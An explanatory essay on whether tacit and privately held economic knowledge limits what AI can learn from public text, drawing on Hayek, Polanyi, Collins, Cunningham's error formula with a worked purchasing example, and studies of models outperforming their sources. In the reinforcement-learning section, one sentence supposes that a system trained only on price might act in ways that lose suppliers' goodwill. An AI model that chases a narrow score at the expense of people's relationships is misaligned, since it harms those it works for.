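# Tacit and privately held economic knowledge as a limit on what AI can learn from public data

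## What does it mean to say that economic knowledge is tacit or privately held?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use in practice but have not put into words, and perhaps cannot. Privately held knowledge has been put into words or data, but its holder keeps it from the public, as firms do with databases, internal messages and trade secrets. Both matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn largely from public data: text, code, images and other records that developers can obtain without access to a firm's or person's private files. If much of the knowledge that makes workers and firms productive never entered those records, a model trained on them may lack it, and how much this limits AI depends on which knowledge is missing and why.

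### What a purchasing manager knows

A purchasing manager at a company that makes bakery ovens, for example, buys sheet steel, motors and control boards from about sixty suppliers. Some of what she knows, such as the grades of stainless steel, the standard freight terms and the law on late delivery, she could have learned from textbooks and websites.

Another part is in her company's files: what each supplier charged over the past five years, how many of its batches failed inspection, and an email thread in which one supplier admitted to trouble at its second plant. This is codified knowledge, meaning that it is recorded in a form others can use, so a new colleague with a login could read it on her first morning. It is also privately held, because the company does not publish it.

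Local knowledge is tied to a particular place and moment, and often only a few people have it. For example, a manager hears on the phone that a firm in the next town has forty motors left over from a cancelled order and needs the warehouse space by Friday. The manager may never write this down, since it will be worth nothing by Monday.

Finally, she has tacit knowledge, which lets her do things that she cannot explain. She can tell during a call that a delivery date will slip, and she can sense when to press on price and when to stay silent. If a trainee asks how she knew the date would slip, she may say that the man on the phone replied too quickly. She may well be right, but her answer would not enable the trainee to do the same.

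More than one of these labels can apply to the same piece of knowledge, because each describes a different property. "Local" refers to what the knowledge is about, "tacit" to whether anyone has put it into words, and "private" to who may see it. If the manager emails her deputy about the forty motors, the fact is still local, but it is now also codified and privately held.

### Hayek on time and place

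The idea of local knowledge comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) distinguishes scientific knowledge, meaning general rules, from "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". It gives the examples of a shipper who earns his living by filling tramp steamers that would otherwise sail half empty, and an estate agent whose knowledge is almost entirely of temporary opportunities. It also mentions knowing of a surplus stock that a business can draw on when supplies fail, which is very close to the example of the forty motors. Hayek was arguing against central planning, but his definition doesn't depend on that argument.

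Local knowledge goes out of date and gets lost in summaries, and both matter for a system that learns from stored records. Hayek thought that economic problems arise only because things change, and that managers keep goods flowing by making new arrangements every day using facts they did not have the day before. A statistician has to count items that differ in location or quality as one kind of thing, but a decision may depend on those differences. A published figure for national stocks of electric motors would not help the purchasing manager find forty of them by Friday.

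In *The Counter-Revolution of Science* (1952), Hayek described a merchant's knowledge as something that nobody can acquire once and for all, and said it may consist of a technique for finding out the circumstances in a given field (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2022). For example, knowing whom to ring to find this week's surplus stocks stays useful for years, even though a list of last year's stocks is nearly useless.

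All the knowledge in Hayek's examples could be put into words. The shipper could tell others which steamer has room, but he has good reason not to, since his income depends on their not knowing.

### Polanyi on knowing more than we can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, was concerned with knowledge that people could not put into words even if they wanted to. In *The Tacit Dimension*, he started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His standard example is that most people can pick out a face they know from a million others but usually cannot say how.

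Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, works the idea out with a bicycle. A cyclist who begins to tip over must steer into a curve on the side of the fall. Polanyi gave the rule for the radius *r* of that curve at speed *v* and angle of imbalance *a*:

*r* ∝ *v*² / *a*

A cyclist who doubles her speed while leaning at the same angle needs a curve with four times the radius. People can ride well without ever having heard of this rule, and memorizing it does not keep a beginner upright. Polanyi explains this by distinguishing focal from subsidiary awareness. The cyclist has focal awareness of the road and the ride as a whole, but only subsidiary awareness of the many small muscular movements that make the ride possible. She relies on those movements without attending to them, so she may be unable to identify them. Attending to similar movements can also disrupt a skill, and a pianist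 who starts to attend to her fingers may have to stop playing.

Polanyi also pointed to an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock when those syllables appeared, but could not identify the syllables when asked. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the result for some years and, by Polanyi's account, confirmed it in 1960. The subjects had learned from examples and their consequences without anyone putting the lesson into words.

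Polanyi concluded from cases like these that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge. Someone who memorises a driving manual still has to learn at the wheel how its sentences apply to pedals and traffic. If he was right, the purchasing department's written procedures are useful only to a person who already knows roughly how buying works. But Polanyi was writing about people, and his examples do not settle whether a machine that handles text needs the same kind of tacit knowledge.

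### Three reasons why knowledge stays untold

Polanyi's examples don't explain why a person cannot tell what she knows. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist of science Harry Collins (2010) divided tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds, according to why a person cannot tell it.

Relational tacit knowledge is what people could tell others but do not. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins attributes this to secrecy and to "mismatched saliences", where people fail to realise what somebody else needs to hear. For example, a purchasing manager may never mention to her deputy that one supplier's quotations leave out the cost of pallets, because she has forgotten that anyone might not know.

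Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. In *Is AI the new breadwinner?*, Serôdio gives the example of people who took up sourdough baking during the Covid-19 lockdowns. They followed recipes timed to the minute and mostly struggled. Humidity, water temperature and the microbes in the starter differed from kitchen to kitchen. Those who succeeded had developed a feel for how sticky and stretchy the dough should be.

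Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and a person gets it by living or working among the members. Collins's examples include the rules of a language and knowing how to cycle in traffic, as distinct from knowing how to balance on a bicycle. The purchasing manager relies on it when she judges how hard she can bargain before a supplier in her trade takes offence.

A study of physicists shows how much an expert judgement can depend on such membership. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) revisit a survey in which Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. One granted that its author, a physics professor, knew how to write a scientific paper, but all of them declined to pursue it. They had never heard of the journal or the author, the citations ran in a closed circle,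 and they considered attacks on relativity long out of date. Collins and Thorne trace this verdict mainly to talk within a closed group of specialists, which language models cannot at present access. The sample was small, and some of these reasons would be easy to write down, but a reader with only the paper would have had trouble telling it from respectable work.

Collins holds that relational and somatic knowledge can in principle be made explicit, but that collective knowledge cannot, "as far as we can foresee". He allows that someone may yet produce a scientific explanation of social life. He also insists that the three kinds of knowledge usually occur together. In his analysis of a master baker, machines can do much of the work, but judging how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable remains a matter of collective knowledge.

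Other scholars dispute parts of this scheme. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, objects that Collins's evidence shows people interacting but does not establish that a group as such knows anything. This matters in practice because, if newcomers learn the customs of a trade through many separate exchanges between individuals, records of those exchanges might contain much of what they learn. *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge* (2015) questions both the definition and the name of the relational category.

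That category includes two different things, oversights and secrets. The recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse is a secret. According to Serôdio, the monks who make it follow a recipe from 1764 with 130 plants, and only two of them know the full formula at any time. A recipe that has been written down is codified even if it is locked away, so it is clearer to call it privately held than tacit. The manager's unmentioned knowledge about the pallets, by contrast, is tacit in the ordinary sense until somebody thinks to ask.

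### How a language model comes to know anything

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the main phase of training, software gives the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Over trillions of words, these adjustments leave the model with a great deal of information about grammar, steel grades and freight terms, because such information improves the predictions.

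A model can learn a rule that no one has written down. English speakers follow many rules of word order that they could not state, and a model learns these from sentences that follow them. But it cannot learn a fact that the text neither states nor gives any evidence of, such as the price that one oven maker paid for motors last March.

Developers then refine the model in a stage called post-training. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of that year's International AI Safety Report, capability improvements increasingly come from this stage. Some post-training relies on human judgement, with people writing example answers or rating the model's own. Cunningham (2026), in *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, observes that a model with human judgement as its standard can reach the limits of human expertise but rarely goes beyond them.

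In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model tries actions, and the training software adjusts it according to a score of the results. The score may again come from human raters, but it can also come from a direct check, such as whether a computer program runs or a proof is valid. With a direct check, the model can find methods that nobody has published. Cunningham's examples include AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to an algorithm and a program tests them. Google used it to find a more efficient way to schedule work in its data centres. Reinforcement learning needs a score that is worth pursuing, however. It is easier to measure the price of a motor than whether a supplier will still do the manager a favour in five years, and a system trained on price alone might well learn to act in ways that lose such favours.

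A model can also receive information at the moment of use, called its context. The manager might paste three quotations and a supplier's email into a chatbot and ask which offer to accept. The model uses that material to answer, but its weights don't change, and it retains nothing after the conversation unless other software stores the material and supplies it again. (Lasting improvement from a deployed system's own experience would be continual learning.) MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) explains that context matters so much because decisions require both general knowledge and facts about the person deciding, such as her planning horizon or risk tolerance. People typically acquire both at once as they learn about a subject, whereas a chatbot gets the general part from training and has to get the specific part from somewhere else.

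### The claim and its three premises

With these terms in place, it is possible to state the claim that public data limits AI. It rests on three premises:

1. Much valuable knowledge is outside public data.
2. A model cannot infer that knowledge from what is public.
3. A model cannot cheaply get that knowledge another way, for instance from context, purchased records or its own trials.

The claim is true only if all of these conditions hold, and each can fail while the others hold. The manager's price history is outside public data, and a model could not work it out from any amount of public text. But her employer can put it in a model's context in a few seconds, so for that employer it is hardly an obstacle. The unstated rules of English fail a different condition, because a model can infer them from public text that never states them.

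Cunningham has put the matter of inference in mathematical form. Cunningham (2025), in *A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs*, begins with a simple case in which a person consults a chatbot only if she does not know the answer and the chatbot's training data contains it. He expects heavy use by programmers who work in Python, a public language with ample documentation, and light use by those who work with proprietary systems. He then allows for answers that lie between known cases. Each question becomes a list of features, *q*, and the true answer is a weighted sum of those features. In the simplest version, the expected squared error on a new question is

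σ² ‖(*I* − *P*)*q*‖²

Here σ² measures the initial uncertainty about each weight, *I* leaves the question unchanged, and *P* picks out the part of it that some combination of earlier questions covers. The error therefore depends only on the part that is left over. A model can answer a new question without error if the question is a combination of earlier ones, but even a thousand more public examples will not help if none of them covers any of the leftover part. Real questions seldom break down into neat sums, and Cunningham offers his forecasts of who will use chatbots as conjectures. The formula is still useful for showing that an answer can be absent from the training data but inferable from it.

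Some versions of the claim conflate them. Brookings' *Why gen AI can't fully replace us (for now)* maintains that someone must put tacit knowledge into words before an AI system can learn or use it. This is too strong as a general statement, because computers have learned to recognise faces, Polanyi's own leading example, from photographs, without anyone explaining how people do it. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) cites vision systems that match or exceed human performance as evidence that AI can extract know-how that used to reside only in human perception. But those systems needed a large supply of examples. To learn how the manager recognises a false promise on a call, a system would need something equivalent, such as recordings of several thousand supplier calls, each matched with the date the goods arrived. Few companies are likely to have kept these.

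Serôdio separates knowledge that nobody has written down because it wasn't worth the effort from knowledge that is hard to write down by its nature. Cheaper recording and transcription reduce the first kind but may do little about the second. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig go further and suggest that detailed sales data now gives managers at Walmart's headquarters the sort of knowledge that once belonged to a local shopkeeper. They present this as an illustration and do not measure it. Even if they are right, the data belongs to Walmart, so a model inside the company could use it but a model with only public data could not.

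A private database and an unspoken skill are therefore different obstacles. The database is already machine-readable, but its owner may withhold it to get payment, to protect it from a competitor or to keep a promise of confidentiality to customers. A contract can remove that obstacle quickly. The purchasing manager's judgement is not recorded in any file, so even if she were willing to share it, a developer would still have to watch her work, record it, or build a system that can learn by practice, as she did. Often both obstacles are present. Recordings that might teach a model to recognise a supplier's false promise would contain the supplier's voice and the company's prices, so both firms would have to agree before anyone outside could use them.

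## When does knowledge missing from public data limit what a model can do?

Until machine learning became practical, the fact that people know more than they can tell set a fairly hard limit on automation. A conventional computer program follows instructions written in advance, so it can do a task only if somebody can state the steps. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, the economist David Autor (2014) called this obstacle Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain which jobs computers had taken over. Bookkeeping and repetitive assembly follow rules that people can write down, and such work had been shrinking. Nobody can fully state the rules for breaking an egg over a mixing bowl or writing a persuasive paragraph, and people still did these things themselves.

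By then, a large engineering effort had already failed because of the paradox. In the 1980s, the builders of expert systems interviewed specialists, turned their answers into "if this, then that" rules, and had computers apply them. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) recounts that these systems succeeded in some narrow fields but failed as a general approach to AI. Engineers who interviewed a purchasing manager in 1985 would have learned her rules on minimum order sizes, but not how to sense, as she could, that a supplier was about to miss a delivery date.

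Learning from examples weakens the argument from tacit knowledge because nobody has to state the rule. The model stores the rule across its weights, where even its engineers may be unable to read it. Autor considered this approach in 2014 and found its results uneven, which was reasonable at the time. But the examples must contain enough evidence to determine the rule, and a model can fail without that evidence even when the rule is short and simple.

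Philosophers disagree about whether a model trained in this way has tacit knowledge, and *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) describes both sides. Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it, which requires internal structure that carries meaning and systematically causes behaviour. Davies himself denied that neural networks have such structure. Collins and Thorne reply that much of the apparent progress of language models comes from people writing down and formalising what they used to say aloud, so the intelligence remains with the people. This disagreement may matter little to an employer if the model predicts late deliveries correctly. But Collins and Thorne also argue that specialists form many judgements in conversations that no model can reach. That matters whether or not models have tacit knowledge, because a model would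 lack the evidence in those conversations.

### When old cases settle a new one

Cunningham's formula for a chatbot's error shows what it means for evidence to be sufficient. He developed it from an earlier post, *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023), about whether systems that learn by predicting what people would do can outperform people.

Each feature of a question *q* is 1 or −1, and the weighted sum that gives the true answer is

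*q*′*w* = *q*₁*w*₁ + *q*₂*w*₂ + *q*₃*w*₃ + …

The weights *w* describe the world and are not a language model's weights. Before the chatbot has seen any cases, its estimate of each weight is zero, with a variance of σ². Its expected squared error is σ² times the squared length of the part of *q* that lies outside the span of the questions it has seen. The span is everything one can make by multiplying those questions by numbers and adding the results.

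Suppose the purchasing manager wants to know how many days late an order will arrive, compared with the average order. Three features matter: whether the supplier is abroad (1) or at home (−1), whether the part is made to order (1) or standard (−1), and whether it is winter (1) or summer (−1).

| Order | Supplier | Part | Season | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the chatbot's training data | abroad | made to order | winter | (1, 1, 1) |
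| In the chatbot's training data | abroad | made to order | summer | (1, 1, −1) |
| In the manager's experience | abroad | standard | winter | (1, −1, 1) |
| The new order | abroad | standard | summer | (1, −1, −1) |

If σ² = 1, someone with no experience has an expected squared error of 3 on the new order. The chatbot's two cases differ only in season, so half the difference between their delays is the effect of the season, *w*₃. The chatbot can also work out the sum *w*₁ + *w*₂, but it cannot tell how much of that sum comes from buying abroad and how much from ordering a special part, because both of its cases combined the two. The new order separates them, so the chatbot cannot predict its delay exactly. The closest point to (1, −1, −1) in the chatbot's span is (0, 0, −1), which leaves a remainder of (1, −1, 0). The chatbot's expected squared error is the squared length of this remainder,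 1 + 1 + 0 = 2.

The manager has only one case to go on. The closest multiple of (1, −1, 1) to the new order is (1/3, −1/3, 1/3), which leaves a remainder of (2/3, −2/3, −4/3). The squares add up to 4/9 + 4/9 + 16/9, so on her own she would have an error of 8/3, which is worse than the chatbot's.

If they pool their cases, the error is 0, because the new order is an exact combination of the three old ones:

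(1, −1, −1) = −(1, 1, 1) + (1, 1, −1) + (1, −1, 1)

Her winter order differs from the new one only in season, and the chatbot's two cases reveal what the season does.

The manager can benefit from the training data without seeing it. Cunningham also derives what a person gains from hearing the chatbot's answer. Suppose that her winter order arrived three days later than average, and the chatbot estimates that the new summer order will arrive one day earlier than average. The chatbot's estimate reflects only the season, so she can infer that summer makes an order one day earlier than average and winter makes it one day later. Going from winter to summer therefore saves two days, and the new order will arrive one day later than average. The chatbot's answer was wrong by two days, but it removed all of her uncertainty. This works only because Cunningham assumes that the manager knows which questions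 the chatbot has seen, though not the answers. Real users don't know this, so they would find it much harder to tell which part of a wrong answer is useful.

### When a known regularity replaces missing data

The chatbot's error can also fall from 2 to 0 without it receiving any private data. Suppose the first two weights are known to be equal, perhaps because a published study found that buying abroad and ordering a special part cause the same delay. The new order comes from abroad but is for a standard part, so the two effects cancel out. The answer is then −*w*₃, which the chatbot can already work out.

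A partial regularity still reduces the chatbot's error, though not to zero. If the first two weights have a correlation of ρ, the error is 2(1 − ρ) under Cunningham's more general formula. A correlation of 0.9 would leave an error of 0.2, a tenth of the original. But the regularity has to be true, because a chatbot that wrongly treated the weights as equal would give a wrong answer and report no uncertainty.

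Missing data limits a model only when the answer cannot be worked out from patterns in public data. A company's secret delivery records may add little if suppliers across the trade behave alike and some have published their figures. But no general truth about the motor trade would reveal which firm has forty motors left over from a cancelled order this week. To judge a record's value for training, it is more useful to ask how well someone with all the public records could predict its contents than whether it is secret.

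Cunningham's formula for the average error over all possible questions makes the same point with a count:

average error = σ²(*p* − rank(*Q*))

Here *p* is the number of features, and rank(*Q*) is the number of questions seen, leaving out any that are combinations of the others. More orders for special parts from abroad would leave the chatbot's rank at 2 and its average error at 3 − 2 = 1. Of the eight possible orders, the chatbot can answer four exactly, those for special parts from abroad and for standard parts from home. Its error on the other four is 2. It would get a perfect score on a test made up only of these familiar combinations. Cunningham suggests a similar explanation for why language models pass aptitude tests for jobs they cannot do.

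How often regularities can make up for missing data depends on how many independent things there are to know in a field. A handful of examples reveals the pattern if there are few, while error keeps falling as experience grows if there are many. In his later essay, Cunningham observes that researchers have found many fields that seemed to have a great many independent parts but turned out to have few. That is encouraging for developers who lack private data. But he is describing fields where researchers looked for a simpler structure and found it, so the observation may not apply to supplier prices, which are set in thousands of separate bargains.

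### Predictions and limits of the formula

The formula implies that chatbots should be strong on well-documented subjects and weak on proprietary systems. Cunningham therefore expects physicians to use them heavily, because their problems resemble ones discussed on the internet, and contact-centre workers to use them less, because their problems do not. Someone with a common model of car should get more help than someone with a custom-built machine. He also expects novices to consult chatbots more than experts do, and doctors to ask about law more readily than about medicine. Use should be high in occupations where people move easily between employers, since this suggests that the same questions come up everywhere.

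The formula may also explain why people have mostly used chatbots as advisers and seldom let them act alone. If most questions at work depend heavily on private information, a chatbot alone will answer them worse than the worker would, but the worker will still do better with its help than without it. Handing a question over entirely makes sense only if the worker has no relevant information that the chatbot lacks. This arrangement would change if employers gave chatbots that private information. Testing these predictions requires comparing how systems perform on published and unpublished material.

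The formula assumes that effects add up, but real effects often do not, so its numbers should not be taken literally. For example, customs might hold up special parts from abroad but let ordinary foreign parts through. In the most extreme case, each of the eight possible orders would have its own delay, unrelated to the others, and a chatbot could answer only about orders it had already seen. Cunningham's simplest version, in which a chatbot either has an answer or does not, amounts to this case.

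The formula also treats every past answer as exact, though public text contains many mistakes. It assumes fixed weights, but Hayek's merchants earned their living from changing conditions. If a supplier moved its plant last month, records from before the move could mislead the manager, even if they cover every combination of features.

Cunningham's note is a draft with sections marked as unfinished, and parts of it are inconsistent. Cunningham proposes in the opening pages that language models have more data than people but are worse at extrapolating from it, yet the formal version assumes that people and chatbots extrapolate equally well. If the opening pages are right, the formula overestimates how well chatbots do on unfamiliar questions, and private data would be worth more to them than the worked example implies.

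### How a model can outperform all of its sources

In some conditions, a model trained on public text can exceed the level of the people who wrote it, despite their mistakes. *Transcendence* (2024) tested this with models trained on the games of chess players rated below a chosen limit. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such model learned from players rated 1000 and reached a rating of 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score about 95 per cent of the points in their games.

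The reason is that weak players make different mistakes from one another. The model assigns a probability to each possible move, and a setting called temperature controls how the software chooses among them. At a low temperature, the software nearly always picks the most probable move. This works like a majority vote, in which a blunder that one player in twenty would make is outvoted by the move most would find.

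Abreu and colleagues tested averaging and two other ways a model might outperform its sources in an artificial world. They built a network of facts about people, places and things with invented names, so that no model could already have been trained on them. They then simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, who wrote short paragraphs. They trained a language model on these paragraphs and had it complete statements of fact.

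Averaging worked even when each expert was right about only 20 per cent of the facts. A model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80 per cent of the questions correctly. About 20 of the experts would give the right answer to a typical question, while the other 80 would give many different wrong answers, so the right answer was usually the most common. When the temperature was raised to 1, so that the model drew answers in proportion to their probabilities, accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

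Voting fails when most people share the same misconception. In that case a model can still do well if the people who know a subject write most of what there is to read about it. For two experts, *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can beat both only if

E[(*r*ₐ(*x*) − *r*ᵦ(*x*)) (*g*(*a*|*x*) − *g*(*b*|*x*))] > 0

Here *r*ₐ(*x*) is how well expert *a* does on question *x*, *g*(*a*|*x*) is that expert's share of the writing on the question, and E is the average over all questions in the test. The condition is that, on the whole, experts who know more about a question also write more about it. In the simulations, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own subjects.

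Much economic knowledge may not meet this condition. Lawyers write about law partly because it brings them clients, but Hayek's shipper would lose money by writing about empty steamers. A good purchasing manager has no reason to publish how she bargains, while students and consultants write freely about bargaining in general. Where people profit from keeping quiet, the public text may come mostly from people who know less, and a model that reproduces the most common view would reproduce theirs. Abreu and colleagues did not study this case, but it follows from their condition.

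A model may also combine facts that no single person has put together. For example, a trade magazine might report that a valve maker gets its castings from a foundry, and a local newspaper might report that the foundry has closed for August. Together, the two reports imply that the valve maker will run short of castings, even though nobody has written that.

In the simulated world, models did much worse at combining facts from different experts' fields than at averaging or choosing among experts. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on single facts and on 80,000 examples that joined two facts from the same expert's field. It recalled single facts almost perfectly, but when a question joined facts from different fields, it was right only 34 per cent of the time. A crude method that guessed from which names and relations tend to occur together was right 20 per cent of the time. Rewording the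 single facts in several ways raised the model's score to 37 per cent, and letting it write out the intermediate fact before answering raised it to over 60 per cent.

A model can therefore fail on a question whose answer its training data fully determines. Missing data does not cause this failure, so adding private records would not fix it. The figures come from a small model working with invented facts, and current systems, which routinely write out intermediate steps, may combine facts far better. Still, a chatbot's failure on a question about a business does not show that it lacked the facts.

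Averaging, selecting and combining knowledge only work if someone has written down the pieces. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills, which may be possible when developers train models against direct checks on results.

### Is tacit knowledge too long to write down, or impossible?

Some of the missing knowledge is tacit, and it is unclear whether it could ever be stated in text. One view is that there is too much of it to write down. Cheng finds this view in Collins's account of bicycle riding, in which the physics of balancing can be fully explained but riders cannot calculate fast enough to use it. If quantity is the only obstacle, better recording and more computing power should eventually overcome it.

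Cheng argues that the obstacle lies in the structure of the knowledge. His example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi* who carves oxen effortlessly. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on how hard he pushed, which depends on the angle of his wrist a moment before. Because every variable continuously affects all the others, Cheng concludes that no number of separate if–then rules can capture such a skill.

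He supports this with an argument about language models. If a set of human-readable rules could fully describe what a language model does, those rules would amount to an expert system. But expert systems are weaker than language models, so no such set can exist, and the valuable part of a language model must be the part that rules leave out.

The argument proves less than Cheng claims. The history of expert systems shows that the rules people wrote in the 1980s were inadequate, not that every possible set of rules would be. Continuous dependence can also be written down, as in Polanyi's rule for the cyclist, which links speed, angle and radius in a single line. A language model is a finite list of numbers with instructions for using them, and an engineer could in principle print it out. No one could learn anything useful by reading the printout, mainly because it would be too long. Cheng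 accepts that a thick enough manual could in theory describe the butcher's skill, and says only that nobody could produce one in practice. His case is much stronger for the narrower claim that no set of rules short enough for a person to use will do everything an expert does.

Even if Cheng is entirely right that some skills cannot be written down as rules, AI might still learn them from examples. He holds that language models succeed because they store knowledge in continuous numbers instead of rules, and that robots have made real progress by imitation and by trial and error. His argument would only rule out teaching these skills through manuals or expert systems. If so, developers should look for the skills in records of experts at work, because what experts write about their work would always leave them out.

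Neither view covers the possibility that some knowledge can be stated briefly and easily, but not by the person who has it. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, looked for such knowledge in mathematics tutoring. They used conversations in which a pupil in the first to fifth grade makes a mistake, along with novice tutors' replies and what expert tutors would have said instead. They gave examples to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and asked it to write out the steps the experts follow in deciding how to respond. For comparison, they used a three-step guide that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing expert tutors.

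They then gave the guides to people who had never tutored mathematics. After exclusions, each version of the experiment had 85 to 99 participants, who read a guide or received none and then wrote replies to pupils' mistakes. Guidance that the model had drawn from the conversations narrowed the gap between novices and experts more than the experts' own account did. It also led GPT-4o itself to write better replies. The model had mainly picked up how experts phrase things to a pupil. Experts may not think to mention this in an interview, since people seldom attend to their own phrasing.

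GPT-4o gave most of the scores, rating how useful, caring and human-sounding the replies were. Cho and colleagues compared a sample of its ratings with those of eight experienced tutors, whose overall judgements agreed well with one another. But these ratings don't measure what pupils learn from the replies. A longer or better set of interviews might also have drawn more out of the experts.

Still, the result suggests that some of what experts fail to mention can be put into words. At least some of what the tutors left out was short enough for a novice to read in a few minutes. The model found it in the tutors' replies to pupils, which somebody first had to collect. A company that wanted a similar guide to its purchasing manager's methods would have to start by recording her calls.

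## How much economically useful knowledge lies outside public text?

Writers on management often state that 80 or 90 per cent of what an organisation knows is tacit, but they do not cite a measurement. Such a measurement would strongly support the first premise of the claim about AI, that valuable knowledge lies outside public data. Without one, estimates of how much is missing have to rely on rougher evidence, such as how much text exists, how much people remember, what firms spend and conceal, and what employers pay for experience.

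### Where the 80 or 90 per cent comes from

*The third place of knowledge management*, a column in the trade magazine KMWorld, puts the tacit share of knowledge even higher, at 95 per cent. The columnist admits to having "no idea" how anyone calculated this, but repeats it because it sounds right to people who have worked as consultants.

Academic authors tend to claim that most knowledge in organisations is tacit without giving a figure. *Corporate Language Model (CLM)* (Avini and Trez, 2026), which proposes a system for capturing companies' unwritten knowledge, starts from the premise that tacit knowledge is the majority of what makes organisations effective. It cites two well-known management books. According to Avini and Trez, Nonaka and Takeuchi showed that companies create knowledge by continually converting it between tacit and explicit forms, and Davenport and Prusak showed that the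 knowledge that matters most in operations resists being formalised. Both statements could be true even if tacit knowledge made up only 10 per cent of the total, so neither establishes that it is the majority.

Nonaka's theory is disputed. Gourlay, in *Conceptualizing knowledge creation*, argues that simpler explanations fit all the evidence offered for its four kinds of knowledge conversion. *Tacit Knowledge and Knowledge Conversion*, which reviews more than 15 years of work on the theory, treats tacit and explicit knowledge as lying along a continuum. This is a reasonable way to describe a purchasing manager who can only partly explain how she bargains. But on a continuum, the percentage of knowledge that counts as tacit depends on where one draws the line, and the people who quote 80 or 90 per cent do not say where they drew it.

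A rival statistic is that 90 per cent of corporate memory exists on paper. In *Have I Perpetuated an ECM Urban Legend?*, John Mancini (2010) of the information management association AIIM describes trying to find its source. He had often used the figure in talks and credited it to a 1998 study by the accountants Coopers & Lybrand. When someone asked for the original, he found many references to the study but no copy of it. He offered a year's free membership to anyone who could send him a copy, or the source of another of his favourite statistics, that 80 per cent of the information in organisations is unstructured. Unstructured information is not tacit. An email, for example, is unstructured because it does not fit into the rows and columns of a database, but anyone with access can read it. People repeating the figure could easily have changed "unstructured" to "tacit", although nobody has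 shown that they did.

Even if the tacit share of knowledge had really been measured at 90 per cent, that figure would be a poor guide to what AI can learn from public data. Most of the explicit 10 per cent would be in private files, so more than 90 per cent would be missing from public text. But a model might infer some of the tacit knowledge from public examples, as it does with unstated rules of grammar, so the share missing from the model could be smaller.

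### Counting text

Text can at least be counted. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a later revised study from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated how much public text people have written, to find out when AI developers would run out of it. The study measured text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words that a language model handles as single items. A token is about 0.8 of an English word and takes up about four bytes.

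To estimate the size of the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list, they took 100 words whose frequency in ordinary web text they knew. They looked up how many results Google reported for each word and worked back to the number of pages in its index, about 250 billion. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, so

250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

When Epoch AI allowed for the uncertainty in each input, its central estimate rose to 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 per cent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of this text is low-quality or repetitive, and Epoch AI judges that developers can use only 10 to 40 per cent of it after removing duplicates. Training on the same text several times makes up for some of the loss. After both adjustments, Epoch AI estimates the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens.

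Villalobos and colleagues also roughly estimated how much text search engines cannot reach. For closed platforms such as Facebook, they estimated how much users had written, then divided by the platform's share of web traffic. Facebook's 3 billion users have written about 100 trillion tokens, and Facebook has 3.6 per cent of traffic, which suggests about 3,000 trillion tokens for the whole web. Starting from Reddit, the same method gives 140 trillion. The average across four platforms was 760 trillion, which they warned might be off by a factor of ten.

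| Text | Tokens | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Indexed web | 510 trillion | accumulated |
| Closed platforms | 760 trillion | accumulated |
| Messages in Meta's apps | 165 trillion | each year |
| Email, without mass mailings and copies | 625 trillion | each year |

The figures for messages and email probably understate the amount of private text. A sample of WhatsApp messages averaged 5.66 words, which Villalobos and colleagues convert to 4.5 tokens. But a token is smaller than a word, so the average should be about 7 tokens, which raises the yearly total for messages to roughly 260 trillion. They also compare one year of email with the accumulated stock of other text. Ten years of email at the same rate would total more than 6,000 trillion tokens, twelve times the indexed web. The email estimate depends heavily on their assumption that a tenth of all emails are original and contain about 50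 words each.

Their own figures include over a quadrillion tokens of messages and one year of email, which puts the indexed web at a little under a fifth of the text in the table. With ten years of email and the corrected figure for messages, its share falls to about a twentieth.

Neither calculation includes the files a purchasing manager would open first, such as price histories and inspection reports. Lesk's much older estimate, in *How Much Information Is There In the World?*, tries to cover everything people write. In the late 1990s he guessed that each of 40 million American knowledge workers wrote a megabyte a year, and multiplied by four to reach 160 terabytes for the world. Books and newspapers came to about one terabyte, so publishers printed less than 1 per cent of what people wrote. Lesk supported the guess with a calculation from paper production, but his inputs give ten times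 the result he reports, so the two methods do not agree. The web has also made public much writing that no publisher would have printed. Of fifty English web pages Lesk sampled, only fourteen looked like material a large library would hold.

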